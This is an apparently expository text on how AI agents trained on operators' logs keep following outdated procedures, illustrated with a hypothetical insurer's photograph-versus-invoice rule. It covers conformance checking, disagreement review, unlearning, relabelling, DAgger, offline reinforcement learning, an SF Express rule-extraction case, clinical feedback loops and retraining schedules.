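*Conformance checking* compares recorded steps with a written procedure. It needs a log of what the agent did and a procedure precise enough for software to check. For example, an old rule had a clerk look at a photograph and tick a box marked "photograph sufficient", and the new rule requires an invoice instead of the tick. The check can then flag an agent that still ticks the box and obtains no invoice.

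| Step | Current procedure | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open claim | Open claim |
| 2 | View photograph | View photograph |
| 3 | Obtain invoice | Tick "photograph sufficient" |
| 4 | Approve | Approve |
| 5 | Notify customer | Notify customer |

Software that lines up the two sequences will report one missing step and one extra step, with four of the five steps matching. A stricter measure compares the transitions from each step to the next. The agent made only two of the procedure's four transitions (open to view, and approve to notify) and added two that don't belong. It therefore scores 2/4 for completeness and 2/4 for avoiding extra transitions, or 50% overall. A test of the final result would give 100%, because the agent approved the claim and told the customer.

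This measure comes from *Beyond Task Success* (Huang, Chua and Wang, 2026), which applied it to handoffs between software agents in a payment system. The study ran 18 language models through 90,000 tasks. A purchase should involve ten handoffs, including a return to the customer for confirmation. Ten of the models sometimes skipped the confirmation when the request sounded definite, such as "Process my payment". A run with this shortcut made eight of the ten expected handoffs and no others, so it scored 80% for completeness, 100% for avoiding extras, and 88.9% for the harmonic mean of the two.

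GPT-4.1 completed every purchase successfully and averaged 99.96% on the new measure. Each shortcut lowers a purchase's score by 11.1 points, so the model must have skipped the confirmation in only four or five of its 1,250 purchases. Skipping was therefore rare for this model, although the paper calls it systematic. An average so close to 100% is easy to ignore, so an insurer would do better to count the approved claims that have no invoice.

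Software can also check rules that do not prescribe a fixed sequence. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules in a formal language for statements about order, such as "every search must eventually lead to a citation". Each rule has a weight, and the score is

C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

If the insurer gave the invoice rule a weight of 4 and four other rules a weight of 1 each, an agent that broke only the invoice rule would score 1 − 4/8, or 50%. With equal weights it would score 80%. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the choice of weights strongly affects the result.

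One study tested seven models on artificial procedures of 2 to 50 actions. Every model was weakest at getting the overall order of steps right. The study's software can also check each action before the agent takes it. For example, it can enforce "no approval without an invoice" by stopping the approval. It can't enforce "notify the customer eventually" in the same way, because the agent might still do it before the task ends.

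In *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026), Vu, Körner and colleagues at the software company SAP tried ordinary process-mining tools on language-model agents. Four agents ran a simulated coffee shop and produced 371 records. Conformance checking showed that the agent taking orders had skipped calculating the total and that another had skipped estimating preparation time. The researchers had provoked some of the failures and did not measure what share of them the tools caught. The study therefore shows that the method works on agents' logs, but not how reliably.

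An agent can also perform a required step incorrectly. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) points out that process software can confirm that a step was completed and its output has the right format, but not that the content makes sense. An agent that obtained an invoice for the wrong car would pass. A language model could judge the invoice's content, although *MANTRA* (2026), a method for generating tests from written procedures, avoids relying on such judges because their verdicts vary. *CXBench* (2026), a test for customer-service agents, combines fixed rules with a language-model judge and grades the business result separately from the process.

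### When the written procedure is out of date

If the insurer's manual still contains the photograph rule, conformance checking will find no violations by the outdated agent and will flag every clerk who asks for an invoice. The manual can also be worse than what people do. Suppose it tells clerks to get the invoice from the customer, which takes two weeks, but the clerks have learned to phone the garage and get it the same day. An agent that copied the clerks would serve customers better, even though it would break the written rule on every claim.

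Vu and colleagues argue that companies need to distinguish useful adaptation from drift that breaks the rules. Their software shows how agents handle similar cases differently, and 14 of the 18 practitioners who tried it chose this as the most valuable information it provided. Someone still has to decide which way is right. Comparing the agent with both the manual and the current staff helps narrow down why it handles a case the way it does.

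| Manual | Current staff | Agent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | Old | The agent follows an obsolete practice |
| Old | New | Old | The manual and the agent are out of date, or the staff have a workaround |
| New | Old | Old | The staff never adopted the rule, perhaps because it doesn't work |
| Old | Old | Old | Either nothing is wrong, or everybody is out of date |

Dates help with the second row. If the clerks' log changes abruptly in month 30 and the manual was last revised in month 12, the insurer can ask whether management told the clerks to change. If it did, the manual is probably out of date. If it did not, the clerks may have found a better method or a way to save themselves trouble, and the log looks the same in both cases.

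The insurer can then assign claims at random to the manual's method or the clerks' for a few weeks and compare how long each takes and how much fraud gets through. Running both at once avoids the difficulty with the original log, where the two procedures never operated in the same month. The insurer can't do this when the written rule is a legal requirement. In the last row, the insurer needs an outside standard, such as a regulator's guidance or the garages' actual charges, because all the sources inside the company agree.

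### Changing one rule to see whether the agent follows

With all of these methods, an insurer waits for practice to change and then looks for the effect. It can also change a rule itself, in a copy of its system that makes no real payments. Xu and colleagues used much the same design when they gave agents two versions of a calendar service that differed in one detail.

The testers choose some claims for which the old and new rules require different actions, and others for which they require the same action. They run the agent on every claim under each rule and keep everything else the same. An agent that follows the rules will change its action only on the first group. An agent that approves claims in that group on the basis of the photograph under both rules is repeating a habit.

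The log contains both the photograph rule and the invoice rule, so an agent could pass by recognising a pattern it has seen. A stronger test uses an invented rule, such as requiring two photographs taken from different sides for every windscreen claim. No clerk ever did this, so the agent can comply only by following the instruction. The result also gives some idea of how the agent will respond to the insurer's next real change.

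Testers should give the agent ordinary claims to process rather than ask it about the rule, since agents that can state a change correctly don't always act on it. Rarer failures take more claims to detect. If the agent ignores the new rule on 5% of claims, a test of 60 claims has a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it ignores the rule on 0.5% of claims, the test needs about 600 claims for the same chance. The test can also miss failures confined to a kind of claim that nobody thought to include.

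In a related test, Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model on 300 artificial tasks, rewarding it mainly for following the procedure, and then gave it familiar procedures with tool names it had never seen. It still improved, which suggests that it had learned the procedures and not just the names. The insurer's test would instead use familiar tools and a new procedure. An agent could do well on renamed tools and still fail that test because it had learned the old procedure so thoroughly.

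### Reviewing disagreements with current staff

The previous test finds only the obsolete practices that somebody thought to test for. To find others, the insurer can have the agent process the same claims as its current clerks, without acting on the agent's decisions, and collect the claims on which the two disagree. Experienced reviewers then judge each one without knowing which decision was the agent's. They might conclude that the agent is out of date, that the clerk made a mistake, or that both decisions are acceptable.

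Reviewing only the claims on which the agent and the clerks disagree saves a great deal of work. Suppose they disagree on 5% of claims, and an obsolete practice accounts for a fifth of those disagreements. A random sample of 200 claims would contain about two examples of the practice, while a sample of 200 disagreements would contain about 40. A reviewer can recognise a single old rule much more easily from 40 similar cases than from two.

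It takes less work to have the agent hand over the cases it is unsure about, but this selects different cases. The simulated agent that Pal and Bhattacharya tested on the purchasing log passed a decision to a person if there were fewer than 50 past examples, if the sums were high, or if past staff had chosen too many different next steps. They measured this variation in bits, where 0 means that everyone chose the same step. With a limit of 2 bits, people handled an average of 2.26 steps per purchase.

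The photograph rule would pass all three checks. The insurer has 36,000 examples, the claims are small, and a five-to-one split between the two procedures has an entropy of only 0.65 bits, below even the strictest limit in the study. The agent would therefore handle these claims itself. It is uncertain when the staff's past decisions varied, and they varied very little during the 30 months when everyone followed the obsolete rule.

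Disagreement review depends on clerks who still do the work and have adopted the new practice. It can't find errors that the clerks share with the agent, so the reviewers should also examine a random sample of the claims on which both agree. At least some of the reviewers should be people whose work the builders did not copy, unlike the reviewer at Vercel.

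## Retraining and other corrections

If reviewers find that the agent still approves small claims based on a photograph, the insurer's options depend on what it knows. It can remove the old records if it knows when the rule changed. To relabel them or edit a written rule, it also needs to know the correct action. To train on results instead of actions, it needs a record of how claims turned out under both procedures.

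### Dropping old records

The simplest correction is to retrain without the old claims. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes retraining on a sliding window, which keeps only the newest records, from retraining on the full history. With a six-month window, the insurer would train on 6,000 claims, all of which follow the invoice rule. Gradually reducing the weight of old records, for example by half every four months, keeps more of the data but also some of the old practice.

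A short window also discards rare cases that are still useful, such as the hailstorm claims. The insurer keeps more of this data if it drops only the outdated step. Suppose each claim takes eight steps and only the decision to approve or request an invoice has changed. Dropping every claim older than six months removes 240,000 of the 288,000 recorded steps, while dropping only that decision from those claims removes 30,000. Someone has to confirm that the other seven steps are unaffected.

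Hospital research gives some support for limiting how much history a model is retrained on. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, tested a model that predicted how many emergency patients a hospital in Western Australia would admit. Retraining it every three or six months reduced the average daily error from 7.4 beds to between 4.0 and 4.5, but the error still grew over the six years. Each retraining used all the earlier records. The researchers suspect that this gave recent shifts too little weight, though they did not test a shorter window.

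A small amount of newer data can also make a model worse. Ma, Jia and Zhang found in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* that a recent model was not automatically better and that routine updating could add variability. When the error was similar for everyone, *recalibration*, which here shifts all the predictions in the same direction, was more reliable than refitting the whole model. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* likewise found that full refitting never did better than recalibration. A uniform shift wouldn't suit the photograph rule, which covered only small claims. Making the agent less likely to approve claims of any size would delay large claims that it already handles correctly.

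### Removing records from a trained model

An insurer that has already paid to train its agent may not want to start again. *Machine unlearning* tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* compares four approaches:

- Exact unlearning retrains the model from scratch without the records. It gives the strongest assurance, but can take days or weeks for a large model.
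- Approximate unlearning estimates how the records influenced the weights and adjusts them to compensate. This often takes hours, but some influence may remain.
- Partitioned training divides the data in advance and trains a separate model on each part, so that builders later retrain only the parts that contained the records.
- Certified unlearning gives a statistical guarantee that little influence remains, so far mostly for simple models.

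How well partitioning works for an outdated rule depends on how the builders divide the data. If they train one model on each month of the log and combine the predictions, they can drop the 30 old models without any new training. If they divide the claims at random, every part contains photograph approvals, so they have to retrain every model. A drawback of the monthly models is that each is trained on only 1,000 claims.

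Unlearning can remove too much or too little. According to the paper, a skin-cancer model that unlearns one group's melanoma cases could become less accurate for patients with similar skin. In a project on outlining the prostate in medical images, models that were only trained further still performed well on data they were supposed to have forgotten. Full retraining reduced that performance substantially.

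The paper is a perspective, not an experiment, and much of its argument concerns patients who withdraw consent, whose records must no longer influence the model. The insurer only needs the agent to stop a behaviour. Removing the photograph approvals does not by itself teach the agent to request an invoice, and it could also remove what the agent learned from those claims about reading photographs. The paper recommends full retraining for small models, which seems sensible for a claims agent of modest size.

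### Relabelling old cases, and DAgger

Relabelling keeps the old claims but replaces the outdated action with the one that would be correct today. For the photograph rule, software could do this in minutes by finding the 30,000 approvals and changing each recorded action to "request invoice". The agent can learn from the new labels when to request an invoice, but not what to do after that, because nobody knows what those invoices would have shown. Only the records from the last six months include examples of a clerk comparing an invoice with a photograph.

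A rule that calls for judgement takes much more work. If the insurer required an invoice only when the damage looked unusual, someone would have to re-examine the old photographs, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each.

Relabelled records still cover only the situations that the clerks reached. *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, adds situations that the agent reaches by itself. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the procedure:

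1. Train a clone on the operators' log.
2. Let the clone handle cases and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask an expert what the clone should have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the expert's answers to the training data, retrain and repeat.

If the agent pays the wrong garage, for example, the expert can show it how to recover the money. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) adapts DAgger for language-model agents that take many turns. In one version, the teacher acts at each turn with probability β, and otherwise the student acts. The teacher labels every turn, including those the student takes. In a 20-turn task with β at 0.9, the student takes about two turns and stays close to the teacher's path. With β at 0.1, it takes about 18, so the teacher labels far more of the situations that the student's mistakes create.

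The expert's time is the main cost. Labelling 100 claims of eight steps each takes nearly seven hours at 30 seconds a step.

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to handle unfamiliar situations, and it does much less to correct outdated demonstrations. Standard DAgger keeps the original log in the training data. Labelling 100 small claims would add 100 invoice requests to a log that already has 30,000 photograph approvals and 6,000 invoice requests. The expert would have to label 24,000 claims before the two procedures were equally common in the log, so the insurer should drop or relabel the old approvals first. The expert also has to know the current rule, because one who missed the change would teach the agent the old practice in even more situations.

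### Learning from results

If the experts themselves are wrong about the correct action, relabelling won't help. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains an agent on the recorded results of past actions, without letting it try anything new. Each record contains a situation s, the action a, the immediate result r and the next situation s′. Many methods estimate Q(s, a), the total result to expect from taking action a in situation s and choosing well afterwards. Averaged over the possible outcomes, it should satisfy

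Q(s, a) = r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The agent then takes the action with the highest Q.

The maximum in this formula covers every available action, including those that no operator ever took. The log has no data on these actions, so the model's estimates of their value are unreliable. Suppose there are ten untried actions, all equally good, and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average, and the agent will prefer that action because of the error. An agent that could try the action would soon discover the mistake. Offline training doesn't allow this, so many offline methods penalise actions that are rare in the log or keep the agent close to what the operators did.

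That precaution favours established practice. A cautious method trained on records from the 30 months of the photograph rule would keep approving claims based on photographs. Without the precaution, the method would be guessing about invoices. Sachdeva and colleagues' proof about unrecorded actions implies that recording more claims of the same kind would not help. Gillette Children's had records of both choices only because its surgeons often disagreed.

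The insurer could have created such records by requesting an invoice for a random 2% of small claims, which would have produced 600 requests over 30 months. But if one claim in 200 is fraudulent, only about three of those would have been frauds, too few to learn much from. The recorded results can also be wrong, since an undiscovered fraud looks like a claim that went well.

### Editing extracted rules at SF Express

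Correcting a written rule can be as simple as changing one line. *Trace2Policy*, published by a team at the Chinese logistics company SF Express in June 2026, gives the fullest account of correcting rules derived from recordings of operators. The operators were two expert auditors who decided whether to approve appeals about liability for damaged parcels and assigned each appeal a category.

Software recorded the auditors' clicks, typing and parts of their screens, with their consent, and the team divided the recordings into 555 cases. A model that can read images turned 476 of these into structured records of what the auditor had consulted, noticed and decided. A language model then extracted rules from the records, and the resulting policy had 62. The team improved it in a repeated cycle:

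1. Apply the rules to a batch of cases and compare the results with the auditors' decisions.
2. Diagnose each error as a missing rule, a wrong rule or a conflict between rules, and group errors that have the same cause.
3. Patch the rules, with one targeted change for each cause.
4. Test for regressions by rerunning earlier cases, and undo the patch if it breaks too many that were previously right.

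Over eight rounds of 10 to 20 new cases each, agreement with the auditors was 90%, 85%, 80%, 90%, 70%, 90%, 80% and 100%. The drop to 70% exposed a misleading cue in a rule added in the third round, which rejected appeals when the system displayed a code for shared liability. The system displays the current code, which an auditor may have entered moments earlier in the same review. The insurer's "awaiting invoice" status would mislead an agent similarly. The team changed the rule to rely on what reviewers wrote about their actions, but these notes can help a live agent only if reviewers write them before the agent has to decide.

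For daily use, a person wrote the rules as a 1,193-line Python program and kept revising it for 22 days. The program made decisions without calling a language model. The table compares it with approving every appeal.

| Test cases | Number | Always approve | Program | Share of auditors' rejections the program matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to tune the rules | 993 | 74.6% | 79.6% | 39% |
| Held out | 1,462 | 76.6% | 77.3% | 29% |
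| Most recent week | 894 | 74.6% | 76.8% | 34% |

The team reports 3,349 cases in the 22-day deployment, but this is the total of the three test sets, and the held-out set dates from before the deployment. The best result, 79.6%, comes from the cases used for tuning. The program beat approving everything by 0.7 percentage points on the held-out cases, well within the margin of error, and by 2.2 points in the most recent week, but the team had used that week's cases to write some of the rules. The program still did better than the language-model system it replaced, which scored 72.7% on the first set, worse than approving everything.

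The evidence for testing each patch is stronger. A practitioner replaced the 62 rules with a four-rule decision tree and skipped the regression test. When five language models applied the rules directly, their accuracy averaged 78.9% with the old set, 66.8% with the new one, and 70.3% with no rules.

After a rule changes, however, a regression test can block the correction. If the insurer added the invoice requirement and reran claims from before the change, agreement with the recorded decisions would fall from 100% to 0%, and the test would undo the patch. The insurer must first relabel those claims or replace them with newer ones. The SF Express team also built an automated version of the cycle that costs $5 to $10 a run, compared with about 70 hours of experts' time. The team deployed this version with the regression test switched off. The test had made no difference to approvals and rejections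 and had lowered accuracy on categories by about five points.

Written rules can also make a capable model worse. On 139 held-out cases, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.7% without rules and 74.1% with the first, unrefined set, while the much weaker Kimi K2.5 rose from 50.4% to 73.2%. The team thinks strong models follow explicit rules even when their own reasoning is better. If so, an outdated rule in a prompt could harm strong models the most.

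An agent can sometimes repair a single outdated step by experiment. Hu and Huang (2026), in *Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution*, simulated a three-step reporting task in which a software revision changed what the commands did. When a step failed, their program tried other commands for that step on a small sample, then checked the whole task. With three such trials it completed 70% of tasks, compared with 24% without trials. It completed 79% when it ignored old demonstrations and tried the available commands, so the outdated examples seem to have led it to waste some of its few trials. The simulation identified the failed step for the program, whereas no step fails when the insurer's agent approves a claim on a photograph.

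### Reviewers' decisions as the standard

The auditors at SF Express still decide every case, and the team treats their decisions as correct. When five or more similar errors accumulate, the system revises its rules again, usually changing one or two. This lets it follow a change in practice quickly. The insurer receives about 33 small claims a day, so if all its clerks began requesting invoices one morning, five disagreements would probably accumulate by evening.

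The same arrangement cannot show that current practice is wrong. If the auditors and the program share a mistake, they agree, and no new round begins. If the program happens to follow a better rule than the auditors do, the cycle will count its decisions as errors and patch the rule to match theirs. The 79.6% therefore measures agreement with the auditors, not how often the parcels' senders or carriers received a correct decision.

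The auditors also saw the program's recommendation before they decided. People tend to accept such advice, so some of the agreement may come from the program's influence. The team calls this the most important caveat for using reviewers' decisions as an evaluation, and proposes a separate study in which auditors decide without seeing the recommendation.

### Records that the model has shaped

The auditors' case is one example of a wider problem with retraining. Once a model is in use, new records partly reflect what it did. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated this with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American health systems. They varied how far clinicians acted on the models' warnings and how well those actions worked.

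In the first scenario, researchers retrained a model that predicted death, keeping its sensitivity (the share of patients who died that it flagged) at 90%. After one retraining, its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) fell by between 9% and 39%. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of specificity when developers built it after a kidney-injury model had been in use. When hospitals used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

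Suppose, for example, that 40 of 100 patients with a certain pattern of symptoms would die without extra treatment. The model warns about all 100, clinicians respond, and only 20 die. A model retrained on these records will estimate the risk for that pattern at 20%. If it then stops giving warnings, clinicians may stop giving the extra treatment, and the risk would return to 40%. The insurer could make the same mistake if its agent's checks deterred fraud and a later version, trained on the resulting records, rated the checked claims as low-risk even without checks.

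A model can also make its own predictions come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so they don't receive ECMO, and they die. After retraining on those deaths, the model predicts 0%. If ECMO has improved in the meantime, the model can't learn this from the hospital's records, because none of these patients received it.

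These effects can mislead anyone who monitors a model's accuracy. In simulations reported in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, an unchanged model appeared to deteriorate as clinicians prevented more of the harm it predicted, which could lead a hospital to update or abandon a useful tool. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) analyses the reverse case, in which a model does harm but its measured accuracy does not fall.

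The numbers come from simulations, but the situation already occurs in medicine. In Scotland, family doctors could see version 3 of a score for the risk of emergency admission before version 4 replaced it, according to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*. Doctors who acted on version 3 may have changed the records used to build version 4.

All these models predict what will happen to patients, while an agent that copies actions also adds its own decisions to the log, as in the earlier feedback formula. Recording the model's involvement helps in both cases. Vaid, quoted in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, urges health systems to track everyone affected by machine-learning predictions. The insurer could mark every claim that the agent handled or advised on, and have clerks decide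 a random 5% without its help. That would provide about 50 independent decisions a month, enough to notice a new rule that affects most small claims but too few to notice a rare exception.

### Losing the people who can correct the agent

Most of these corrections need someone who knows the work well. In *Fading Memories*, Gerlach and Lange (2026) argue that using machine learning gradually removes such people. Employees practise a task less once a system performs it, so they forget what they knew or leave, and new employees learn less. Meanwhile, the model becomes outdated and needs people to provide new training data, check which variables still matter and judge its errors. According to *The AI knowledge trap*, a summary from Gerlach's university, the University of Passau, employees may also adopt the outdated model's decisions as their own knowledge. Their corrections would then repeat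 the model's mistakes.

The study combines earlier research into a theory and contains no new data, so it does not show how fast or how often the loss happens. Still, the mechanism fits some systems in use. If one person supervises Vercel's agent for several years, their replacement may never have done the job by hand.

Earlier simulations by Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues (2021) were more encouraging. *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning* modelled organisations in which both people and machine-learning systems acquire knowledge. Human adjustments to the systems mostly helped, but under certain conditions they helped less or did harm. Relying on the systems' knowledge could help an organisation learn even in a turbulent environment, if it invested heavily in setting them up and coordinating them with people.

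The two studies are compatible. The simulations support letting people correct the system, and the theory explains why an organisation may run short of people who can. The four-rule decision tree at SF Express shows that a person who knows the work can still make a harmful adjustment, so a company needs a test as well as an expert. Having the insurer's clerks decide some claims without the agent would also keep them in practice.

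### When to retrain

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the timing as a balance between the cost of retraining and the cost of a model's mistakes. In a simple version, retraining costs R, and each month of age adds c to the model's monthly losses. If the insurer retrains every T months, its average monthly cost is

R/T + cT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2R/c). With R at $8,000 and c at $1,000, the best interval is four months. This assumes that the model deteriorates steadily, which suits gradual changes in the kinds of claims that arrive.

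Evidence from a children's hospital in Perth supports retraining on a regular schedule. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, simulated five years of use there. A model that was never retrained was wrong by an average of 10.6 beds a day in 2024, compared with 1.8 for one retrained weekly. Over the whole period, monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly. The model's ability to rank patients by risk declined much less than the accuracy of its bed forecasts, so a hospital that monitored only the ranking could have missed most of the problem.

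The alternative is to retrain when software detects drift. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared the two approaches in 3,933 simulated runs that limited how many times each policy could retrain. One policy retrained when recent errors passed a threshold, and another when a statistical test found that the error rate had changed. The table gives average accuracy on artificial data after the drift, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

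| Type of change | Fixed schedule | Error threshold | Statistical test | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Recurring | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

The error threshold used up most of its retrainings on random fluctuations before the real change, and the statistical test often missed gradual changes. Both did better than the schedule when the data switched back and forth, though possibly by chance. Models that learned a little from every new case needed no retraining policy. Dasari used a simple linear model and assumed that the correct answer arrived immediately, whereas an insurer may wait months to learn that a claim was fraudulent.

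Other results favour responding to drift. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) found that, when the correct answers arrived late, a learned policy did better than a fixed schedule that updated equally often. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a six-year study of a model for kidney injury after a heart procedure. Monitoring led to one retraining and two recalibrations, and gave better-calibrated predictions in a comparison that included yearly retraining. A schedule is therefore a reasonable default, with monitoring to catch changes between the scheduled dates. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* describes such a plan for a laboratory test. Its developers intend to retrain every six months and after any alert,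 replacing the current model only if the new one does at least as well on recent data.

A known rule change calls for action on the day it takes effect. If the insurer waited for the next retraining on a four-month schedule, the delay would average two months, and an agent that handled every small claim would process about 2,000 of them the old way. In medicine, *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* reports that models trained on an older definition of sepsis performed erratically when researchers tested them against the definition that replaced it in 2016. No published study seems to have compared retraining at a rule change with retraining on a schedule, so the case for retraining at the change rests mainly on the arithmetic above.

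Before they retrain, the builders have to drop or relabel the old approvals, which still make up most of the log. Until there are enough invoice cases to train on, the insurer can program its claims software to refuse any small claim without an invoice and send it to a clerk. The clerk's decisions become the first examples of the new procedure.
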